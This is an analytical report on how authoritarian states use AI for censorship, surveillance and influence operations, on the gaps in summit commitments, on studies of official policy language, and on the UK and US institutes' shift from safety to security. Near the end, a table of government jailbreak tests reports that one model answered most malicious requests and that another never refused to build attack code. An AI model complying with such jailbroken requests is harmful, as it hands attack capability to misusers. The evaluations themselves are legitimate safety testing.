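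Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but someone who asks in only one language may never notice what an answer leaves out. When Baidu's Ernie model described a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, its English answer mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, while its simplified Chinese answer warned the user to resist cults. Fergus Ryan, the lead author, has called such distortion "informational gaslighting", a phrase that CIVICUS used in the title of *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

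Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent and Baidu sell smaller companies tools that screen text, images, audio and video. Tencent's system can also check workplace group chats. AI now does much of this screening, but about 100 job advertisements from 2025 show that companies still want people to judge satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Most of these jobs paid between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and reviewers often had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

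Commercial models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages because few customers would pay for better ones, so the state is funding the work. In 2023 the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It aims to build a platform that would collect posts in these languages, classify the emotions in them and warn the authorities about emerging topics. The laboratory also wants to cover countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. These include Turkey and the Central Asian states, which together have more than a million Uyghur speakers.

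Ryan and colleagues say only that the government is developing such tools and in some cases testing them, and a research aim is weaker evidence than a working system. But the language barrier that has given Uyghur speakers some protection may not last. Any developer that made its model better at Uyghur, even for good reasons, would also make it more useful to the police.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

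Procurement notices cannot show whether AI makes repression more effective, but *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier statistical study of facial recognition, gives some evidence that it does. The study examined whether Chinese authorities buy the technology after unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

"AI-tocracy" draws 9,267 instances of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It also identifies purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies among nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other public-security bodies made 28,023 of these purchases.

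Local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. This alone does not prove that the unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. The researchers therefore used the weather as an instrumental variable. Weather affects whether people gather in the street, but it should have no direct effect on whether the police buy software. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the results were similar.

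Testing whether the technology works was harder, because the police buy it where they already expect trouble. The researchers looked at whether weather that favours protest had less effect in places with more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated:

*unrest* = *a* × *W* + *b* × (*W* × *AI*) + other factors

*W* measures how much the weather favours unrest, and *AI* is the facial-recognition capacity that local public-security bodies had built up by the previous quarter. If *a* is positive and *b* is negative, good protest weather leads to unrest, but less so where the police have more AI. The estimates showed this pattern for police AI but not for AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the pattern is unlikely to exist only because richer or more modern cities were calmer.

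The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first public-security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to begin exporting, although that likelihood could still be low if few companies exported before. Buying tools to control protesters at home may therefore have helped build an export industry.

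These findings assume that the weather affected the outcome only through unrest, but a storm might also damage the local economy or keep the police indoors. News reports miss some protests, although the researchers found similar numbers in Radio Free Asia's coverage. The contracts do not show how the police used what they bought, and the researchers inferred a political motive from the contracts' timing. Their main analysis left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's public-security purchases, so the results may not represent the region where repression has been most severe.

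Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and events after the period they studied support that caution. Years of spending on surveillance did not prevent protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022. But Ryan and colleagues report that police traced even some protesters who had covered their faces, visited them at home and warned them not to do it again. Surveillance may have made people more afraid to hold another protest. The data used by Beraja and colleagues end before Chinese police began using language models, so their figures cannot be applied to the newer systems.

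### Russian policing and autonomous weapons

Russian police first used facial recognition to identify people who had already joined anti-government demonstrations. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police began intercepting people before they could protest, according to The Signal (2023). This is consistent with the arrests that researchers have documented in the Moscow metro before major holidays. It is unknown how many protests the cameras prevented, because Russians may also stay at home for fear of prison.

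The public record on Russian military AI is clearer about diplomacy than about particular weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes UN talks in 2024 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most governments agreed that international law already rules out such a weapon if its users cannot reasonably anticipate or control its effects. Russia was one of the few that disagreed. It also insisted that governments agree on a definition of these weapons before discussing rules, although more than a decade of talks had failed to produce one. The talks work by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can hold up the rest.

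Russia's position suggests that it wants to keep its options open, but does not prove that it has used an autonomous weapon in Ukraine. Proof would require battlefield evidence, such as captured hardware, and even this might not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

### Can AI help activists too?

Feldstein and Joshi argue that the same AI technologies also help people resist authoritarian governments, by allowing activists to organise, expose corruption and hold leaders to account. In Nepal and Bangladesh, for example, young protesters mobilised public anger about nepotism and forced their leaders from office.

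These examples are mainly about smartphones and social media, so they are weak evidence about AI. Activists could use a language model to translate appeals or search leaked accounts, but a government can use the same model with police files, bank records and camera footage that activists do not have. Cheaper AI may therefore help both sides but help the state more.

### How far influence operations spread

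People who run influence operations often use a foreign company's model, which gives that company a chance to notice them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes campaigns that the company calls Dark Clark (Russian) and Bogus Bylines (Iranian).

The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America under an invented director, Mia Clark. They recruited local staff who apparently did not know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The staff wrote much of the institute's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

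One recording appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. OpenAI did not name the publications, but Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, found columns by one of the invented writers, "Ervin B. Hoskins", in Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor and a small Florida newspaper.

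OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale. Most campaigns it finds score 1 or 2. The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many people believe it. The Iranian articles reached real publications, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, but drew few comments or reactions. An official denial shows that a rumour has worried the authorities, though it may also introduce the rumour to people who had not heard it.

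Two campaigns that OpenAI attributed to China spread much less. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that wrote prompts in simplified Chinese asking for posts in which supposed Americans criticised data centres. OpenAI suspected a link to a Chinese government contractor, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Americans were already debating the issue, and 32 per cent of respondents to one poll opposed data centres in their area. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The other campaign falsely claimed that hackers or others had compromised ChatGPT users' data, and most of the posts that OpenAI identified got little or no response.

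AI seems to have reduced the effort these operations take more than it has changed their methods. OpenAI said that the October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era, but that AI made some of the work easier. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

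### Which uses come to light

Companies can report only what happens on their own platforms. OpenAI would not see an operator who ran DeepSeek on a private server, and it does not catch every operator who uses ChatGPT. Suppose there were 100 influence operations in a year, and 40 of them used ChatGPT. If OpenAI caught a quarter of those 40, it would report 10. If it then became twice as good at catching them, it would report 20, even though the number of operations had not changed.

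This probably makes American models look more central to authoritarian propaganda than they are. It may also make operators look careless, since careful ones are harder to catch. Anthropic's cases of transnational repression have the same limitation.

Companies also choose what to publish. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has an interest in building data centres, and one of the two Chinese campaigns attacked OpenAI. In this case the company did not exaggerate, since it rated the campaigns 1 and 2 and did not blame China for public opposition to them.

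Outsiders can sometimes correct a company's assessment. In 2024, OpenAI gave an operation called Stop News a rating of 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI acknowledged. The Bolivian government's denial also provides evidence from outside OpenAI, confirming that the rumour had spread.

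Evidence from inside China is biased in other ways. Police bureaus that want to look modern announce their new AI systems, while more secretive agencies may publish nothing. Leaks depend on who had access to the files and was willing to take the risk, so the best-documented region is not necessarily the one with the most surveillance. The contracts that Beraja and colleagues used are closer to a complete record, but they cover only the purchases of one technology that the government published.

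These sources therefore cannot show how common each kind of use is, or what share involves frontier models. They can show that particular uses exist, which is enough to check whether a summit commitment would apply to those uses.

### Six uses tested against the Seoul commitments

In Seoul, companies committed to keep severe risks from their frontier models below thresholds that each company sets. These are the most specific promises from the AI summits, so they are a fair basis for comparison. The six uses below differ in who the user was and whose technology they used.

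| Use | User | System and developer | Did the developer sign in Seoul? | Would the commitment cover the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on arrest and bail in Shanghai | Prosecutors | 206 System, iFlytek | No | No: the system is doing its intended job |
| Profiling of prisoners in Fujian | Provincial prison administration | DeepSeek's model | No | No: the companies did not promise to refuse any customer |
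| Blocking of pictures of Uyghur protests | Zhipu, which has to follow Chinese content rules | GLM, Zhipu | Yes | No: the commitments do not treat censorship as a severe risk |
| Detention of protesters in the Moscow metro | Police | Sfera, the metro's face-recognition surveillance system | No | No: it is not a frontier model |
| Fake documents and recordings in Latin America | Russian operators with no proven link to the state | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Yes | No: the harm is well below the catastrophic risks the commitments address |
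| Posts against American data centres | Probably Chinese operators, with a suspected link to a government contractor | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Yes | No, for the same reason |

The commitments would not cover any of the six uses, although the developers in three of them had signed. The gap comes from what the companies promised. Zhipu, for example, could keep its promise in full while its service returned a blank for every picture of a Uyghur protest. Persuading iFlytek and DeepSeek to sign would therefore not close the gap, and adding similar cases to the list would not change the finding.

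The commitments could restrain a state in other circumstances. If a model could help a government's hackers shut down a power grid, its developer might have to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model. A company could also set a threshold for mass persuasion. But the operators in these cases used ChatGPT to write posts, documents and scripts that a person could also have written, though more slowly, so a threshold for exceptional persuasive ability would probably not have applied to their use.

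OpenAI banned the accounts in both ChatGPT cases without needing a summit commitment. It does not allow access from Russia, and the operators there had used VPNs to hide their location. A ban interrupts an operation and can expose it, but the operators can still open new accounts or move to an open-weight model.

Bans cannot affect a state that uses its own country's technology, so the companies with the most freedom to act have the least control over repression inside China and Russia. In Shanghai, iFlytek would have to refuse its own government. In Fujian, DeepSeek could not cut off the prisons if they ran their own copy of its model. Zhipu could technically turn off its filter, but doing so would break Chinese rules. Moscow's police do not depend on a foreign chatbot to search the metro for protesters.

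A future summit could ask companies to look for misuse by governments, ban the accounts responsible and publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this voluntarily, and a summit commitment would make it a promise that outsiders could at least partly check. That commitment would apply to the two ChatGPT cases and to the surveillance work that Anthropic disrupted. A separate commitment to disclose political filters would apply to Zhipu. The other three uses would need commitments from governments.

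Existing government commitments are too general to settle those three cases. The two summit texts in which China endorsed human rights do not mention courts, prisons or police cameras. The UN resolution of March 2024 is more useful to a critic because it invokes human rights law. But China and Russia could reply that their systems comply, and the resolution gives no one the power to decide whether they do. A Russian weapon would be even harder to challenge, since the resolution does not cover military AI.

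China's own Global AI Governance Initiative opposes manipulating public opinion, and this commitment is the closest match to any of the six uses. If a Chinese government contractor did pay for posts by invented Americans, the campaign broke that principle. Before another government could make that case, it would have to prove the link to the Chinese state, and so far the public evidence is one company's suspicion.

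## What studies of official language find

Governments that sign the same summit text may mean different things by "safe" AI, as China's standard for generative AI shows. Researchers have looked for wider patterns in official documents by counting words with software or by reading and labelling passages themselves.

### How a semantic network study works

A semantic network study maps which words appear near each other in a set of documents. Researchers choose the documents and join phrases such as "high risk" so that the software counts each phrase as one term. The software then moves a fixed-length window through the text, one term at a time, and records which terms appear in it together. It links two terms if they appear together more often than chance would predict.

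A term's degree centrality in the network is the share of other terms it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality also depends on how well connected those terms are, so a term with a few well-connected neighbours can outrank one with many poorly connected neighbours.

A third measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), shows how closely two terms are tied:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] / −log₂ *P*(*x*, *y*)

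*P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the two terms only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict. None of these measures takes account of meaning, so "AI must be safe" and "AI need not be safe" would produce the same link.

### Three networks from Brussels, Washington and Beijing

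Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied this method with a window of 15 terms to EU, American and Chinese policy texts that they date to 2023–2025. Their examples include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links (degree centrality) | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
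| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling, content |
| Word most closely tied to safety (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Windows that this word shares with safety | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Shared windows expected by chance | about 213 | about 2 | about 50 |

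A term's degree score is the share of the 49 other terms in its network that it is linked to. "High risk" is linked to 18 terms in the EU texts, "risk" to 19 in the American texts, and *anquan* to 14 in the Chinese texts.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the name "AI". In the EU, AI is a product that needs a certificate before it can be sold. The check against the law is called a "conformity assessment", and an organisation authorised to carry it out is called a "notified body". In the United States, AI is a system that engineers make more reliable, while separate agencies manage its risks in schools, workplaces and banks. In China, AI is part of the country's infrastructure, and the state has to keep it from disturbing social order.

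They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three systems have no common unit for comparing results. In their view, coordination fails because governments lack a shared object to regulate, and agreeing on values would not solve that.

### How much the numbers can support

The word for safety has 14 links in each of the Chinese, EU and American networks, although Guo and Zhang describe the Chinese word, *anquan*, as a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones. *Anquan* ranks first in the Chinese network only because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. The Chinese word for research and development is a more important bridge between terms. It scores 0.30 on Guo and Zhang's measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, while *anquan* scores 0.05.

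Translation makes *anquan* look more distinctive than it is. The software counted "safety" and "security" separately in English but could not in Chinese, where *anquan* covers both. A Russian text might show a similar pattern for the same reason. A fairer comparison would merge the two English words before building the networks.

The association between "safety" and "robustness" in the American texts seems to rest on a single use of "robustness". Each use of a word can fall within at most 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The score is high because 14 of those windows also contain "safety", about seven times as many as chance would predict. If the drafter had chosen another word in that passage, the leading American result would have disappeared. The EU finding is the most secure of the three, because "health" appears 83 times in the EU texts, while "stability" appears about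 nine times in the Chinese texts.

The windows probably covered longer passages than the researchers intended. They set each window at 15 terms to match the length of a complex clause. A window that moves one word at a time should produce roughly as many windows as there are words, but the scores imply only about 2,000 windows for all the American texts. Biden's order alone fills 36 printed pages, so the software must have skipped most of the words or much of the text. If it skipped words, two terms could share a window while standing several sentences apart.

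The choice of documents may explain many of the other findings. Guo and Zhang do not list their documents, but the American results closely resemble the text of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The Blueprint is about "automated systems", the most frequent term in the American texts. It recommends extra protection in health, work, education, criminal justice and finance. These nearly match the five terms with the highest eigenvector scores, although "finance" occurs only six times. Terms that appear together in a list raise one another's scores, so a repeated list could create the pattern that Guo and Zhang interpret as regulation by sector.

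This resemblance does not prove that they used the Blueprint, which predates their stated period. If they did, their picture of American regulation draws heavily on a non-binding paper with a disclaimer that it is not government policy.

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses the word "security" more than 30 times in its first ten pages, whereas Guo and Zhang count 25 uses in all their American texts. Their software may have treated phrases such as "national security" as separate terms, which would make security look less important in American policy than it was. The order also defined the models of greatest concern by the serious risks they might pose, including help with biological weapons and the evasion of human control. Describing American policy as mainly about reliable products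 leaves out much of this.

### Threats and risks in American documents

The same word can appear in a warning about an enemy and in a plan for routine inspections. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to separate such uses by reading 25 American "speech acts", including official reports, expert statements and news articles. They searched government websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and included some with conflicting views. The expert statements came from scientific groups and individuals, and the news articles from CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often the codes appeared, alone and together.

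"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. The researchers had looked for documents about security, so these totals cannot be used to measure how much of American AI policy concerns it, and comparisons between documents are more useful.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based from risk-based securitisation. Threat-based texts identify an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures, combining the security and geopolitical framings. Risk-based texts are closer to a safety framing. They deal with possible future harm that may have no single culprit, and call for precautions and monitoring.

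The contrast is clearest between Biden's order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codes in the order and 3.3 per cent in the commission's report. "Militarization" made up 1.6 per cent in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report, which mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" also made up 43.7 per cent of the codes in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, but a high share was to be expected because that report was about AI and national security.

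### What drives securitisation, and what follows from it

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate strongly affects which form it uses. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries, and rivalry with other powers reinforces the habit. Civilian departments already have regulatory tools and tend to treat a new danger as something those tools can manage. Scientists more often present all of humanity as under threat, which the two researchers call macrosecuritisation. An example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

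These explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot distinguish them from others. The commission's report and Biden's order came from different kinds of institution, but they also appeared four years apart, under different presidents, with ChatGPT released in between. The researchers considered whether the president's party mattered, since most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term. They found the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, from 2020, put little emphasis on immediate threats.

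Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also infer that threat-based language can justify secrecy, divert money from other priorities and encourage governments to militarise AI and take less care. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. They prefer risk-based language because it fits more easily with ordinary regulation and international agreements, although it can make insecurity seem permanent.

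They do not assume that national security measures always harm other countries. If Washington made companies protect their models from Chinese theft, the same protection would also keep those models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons to stop the technology from reaching its adversaries, and this lowered the risk for everyone. In their view, the effect depends more on which danger officials emphasise and which measures they choose than on whether they claim to protect the nation or humanity.

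These consequences are inferred from theory and historical comparison. The study did not check whether any of the 25 texts led to a law, budget or programme, and the commission only recommended a Manhattan Project. The texts can show that officials had a justification available for exceptional measures, but not that the language caused anyone to adopt them.

### One vocabulary for different objects?

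Researchers who read American and Chinese documents in the original languages found more agreement than Guo and Zhang's networks suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 430 passages from 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese, collected in April 2024. The researchers rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy.

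Reliability was one of the strongest matches between the United States and China. Guo and Zhang present it as a typically American way of thinking about safety, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that China's industry ministry and a related think tank describe it in similar terms, and that a Chinese standard requires specific tests for it. The two countries also had similar ideas about telling users how a system works.

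Agreement was weaker on what governments should do. In American documents, the test was whether a model would make chemical or biological weapons easier to build than they would be without AI. A Chinese evaluation instead listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An answer that repeated a school textbook's warning about a chemical might pass the American test because it adds no danger, but fail the Chinese one because it contains forbidden content.

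Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for subjects the two countries could talk about, which may have made them more alert to similarities. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how consistently different readers would rate the same passage. Sixteen of the documents came from companies, whose views may differ from their governments'. But their method let them compare definitions, which a count of neighbouring words cannot do.

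Other research also makes it hard to assign one idea of AI to each government. *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a study of American, Chinese and EU documents, finds that all three present AI's risks as manageable. Early results from Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the national strategies of 86 countries, suggest that governments usually combine several frames.

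A weaker version of Guo and Zhang's claim fits this evidence better. The three governments worry about many of the same failures but classify them differently and assign them to different officials. This makes test results hard to exchange, but it does not mean the governments have no shared subject to discuss.

### What happened after the texts

Two of the studies, Guo and Zhang's and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's, use Biden's order as an example, and Siddiqui and colleagues drew much of their evidence about American policy from it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Much of what these studies describe as the American approach may therefore be specific to the Biden administration. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that major AI companies adopted national security language in their submissions on Trump's AI Action Plan.

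Some practices continue after the text connected with them is revoked. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that two Trump-era memos require federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI", in language similar to some of Biden's policies. In June 2026 Trump issued an order asking companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* calls this a fundamental change from his earlier hands-off approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not have the word "safety" in its title, so a study of titles would record a move away from safety at the same time as the government was asking to test more models.

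Some of the most important texts are not public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not released its framework for these tests by mid-October 2026. Researchers cannot analyze the wording of unreleased documents, and this problem is worse for documents from police and intelligence agencies.

Public language can differ greatly from conduct. The leading Chinese terms that Guo and Zhang publish include no word for surveillance, although Chinese police use AI widely for it. "Surveillance" appears 42 times in the American texts, but it may come largely from the Blueprint, a paper that says it does not limit lawful policing or intelligence work. In the EU list, the word appears only in "market surveillance", which means checks on products. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African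 governments' statements on AI, warns that public framing can shape agendas without reflecting what governments do.

### A text that all three could sign

The EU, the United States and China have all endorsed the summit texts from Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Differences in official language therefore do not prevent a joint declaration, but they do affect what it would achieve. If the three promised only to make AI "safe", European officials could offer a certificate as proof, American officials a reliability test, and Chinese officials a record of blocked content.

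A more useful text would describe a test and leave each government to carry it out under its own laws. For example, the signers could agree to measure whether a model gives an untrained person more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does. The EU could add the result to a product's technical file, the United States could request it before release, and China could require it when a company registers its model. Negotiators would still have to choose between measuring added danger and looking for forbidden content, but they would not need to agree on a general theory of safety. Reliability would be another good subject, since American and Chinese documents already define it similarly.

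Clearer wording would do much less to restrain repression. A text could oppose, equally clearly in English and Chinese, the use of face recognition to find and detain peaceful protesters. The Chinese government would still have reason to reject it, because Chinese police trace protesters this way and the government wants them to continue. The three governments would be discussing the same technology but would disagree about what police may do with it.

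## Case studies of safety institutes that turned to security

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The institutes' records before and after the renaming give some evidence of whether their funding, staffing and work shifted to match the new names.

These before-and-after cases have no control group, which limits what they can prove. Nobody knows what the British institute would have done in 2026 under its old name, and other things changed around the same time. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January 2025, and improvements in AI models' hacking and biology abilities might have pushed any testing body towards security. Institutes that kept their names, such as South Korea's, offer only a rough comparison because Britain's has far more money. The cases can still rule out a new name as the cause of anything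 an institute was already doing before the change.

### The institutes under their old names

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce the government set up in April 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate on advanced AI and no power to regulate. They mainly tested models, including for whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Much of what they called safety work was therefore already about deliberate misuse.

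Britain had committed about £100 million to its institute until 2030 and employed dozens of researchers there. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Some critics thought the institutes neglected fairness and bias, while others thought they neglected innovation and national competitiveness. In 2025, both governments moved further from a focus on fairness and bias, and the American government moved towards a focus on innovation and competitiveness.

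### What Britain added and dropped

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

In the letter, Kyle (2025) announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He expected the institute to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. He also described its work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, which have both civilian and military uses. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

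The letter ruled out a focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. It is less clear how much work the institute dropped, because on the same day Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". If so, the institute had little work on bias to drop.

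Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, sees a sharper change in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. The institute had previously tested models' effects on society and their ability to manipulate people. It then replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. Rachovitsa thinks the new research agenda leaves little room for these subjects. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the change as broadening the mandate to cover both safety and security. The entry dates the change to January 2025, a month too early, so its details may be unreliable.

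Both readings are partly right. The institute gained a team but stopped covering some subjects that matter for authoritarian uses of AI. A body that leaves freedom of speech to others has no obvious reason to check whether a Chinese model suppresses facts about the Uyghurs.

Kyle's statement also included some geopolitical framing. He wanted "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI, and said Britain would share the institute's research with allies. But he kept one concern from the safety framing, that models themselves could become dangerous without human control. In December 2026 the institute was still studying whether people can oversee advanced models, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which suggests that its work on loss of control continued after the name change.

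The British institute's budget seems to have grown. The original £100 million, spread evenly over seven years, would have been about £14 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies that Britain now spends roughly $80 million a year. The two British figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the gap is large. There is no evidence that the name caused the increase.

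Since the change, the institute, known as AISI, has published tests of American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest hacking tasks, according to Digital Today. In two out of ten attempts, it also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial controls. All of these tests concern hacking, which the institute also tested for before the change.

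### Two new names in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

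The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw continuity, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This is fair for testing, since the centre still looks for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. But according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its tasks also include assessing international competition in AI and the adoption of foreign systems. This was a real addition, since critics had complained that the first institutes neglected national competitiveness.

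The centre's present mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is more openly geopolitical than Britain's. The centre must look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Its evaluations of security risks focus on "demonstrable risks". Rachovitsa objects that this treats other harms as hypothetical, and that they will stay speculative if nobody studies them. She also reports that NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

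The word "super intelligence" in the centre's name comes from a directive of 29 September 2026. The directive requires federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The 2025 renaming brought the centre new work, but this one barely changed its tasks.

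The security framing has not brought the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million, the same as in 2024. It has also lost staff. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. Critics told ABC News that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

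ABC News also reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. However, NIST lists two documents issued under the centre's newest name, one about responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft about measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a task. The centre therefore either resumed publishing or never stopped completely. The first document also suggests that it still works on accidents, despite its mission's emphasis on adversaries. The government's framework for testing frontier models is a clearer case of secrecy, because officials finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

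### American tests of Chinese models

In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release. Since the 2025 change, the model evaluations that NIST lists in the centre's news have focused on Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had told the centre to publish evaluations of China's most advanced models. The table shows five of these evaluations, the last carried out jointly with Britain.

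| Chinese model and date of report | Comparison models | Ability | Security and safeguards | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests after a jailbreak; American models answered 8 per cent | Cost, downloads, Communist Party narratives |
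| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | 40 per cent on a hacking test, against GPT-5's 73.5 | None in the published summary | Downloads, censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | None in the published summary | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier | Known hijacking attacks never worked, but the model never refused to build attack code | Developer's revenue and market value |
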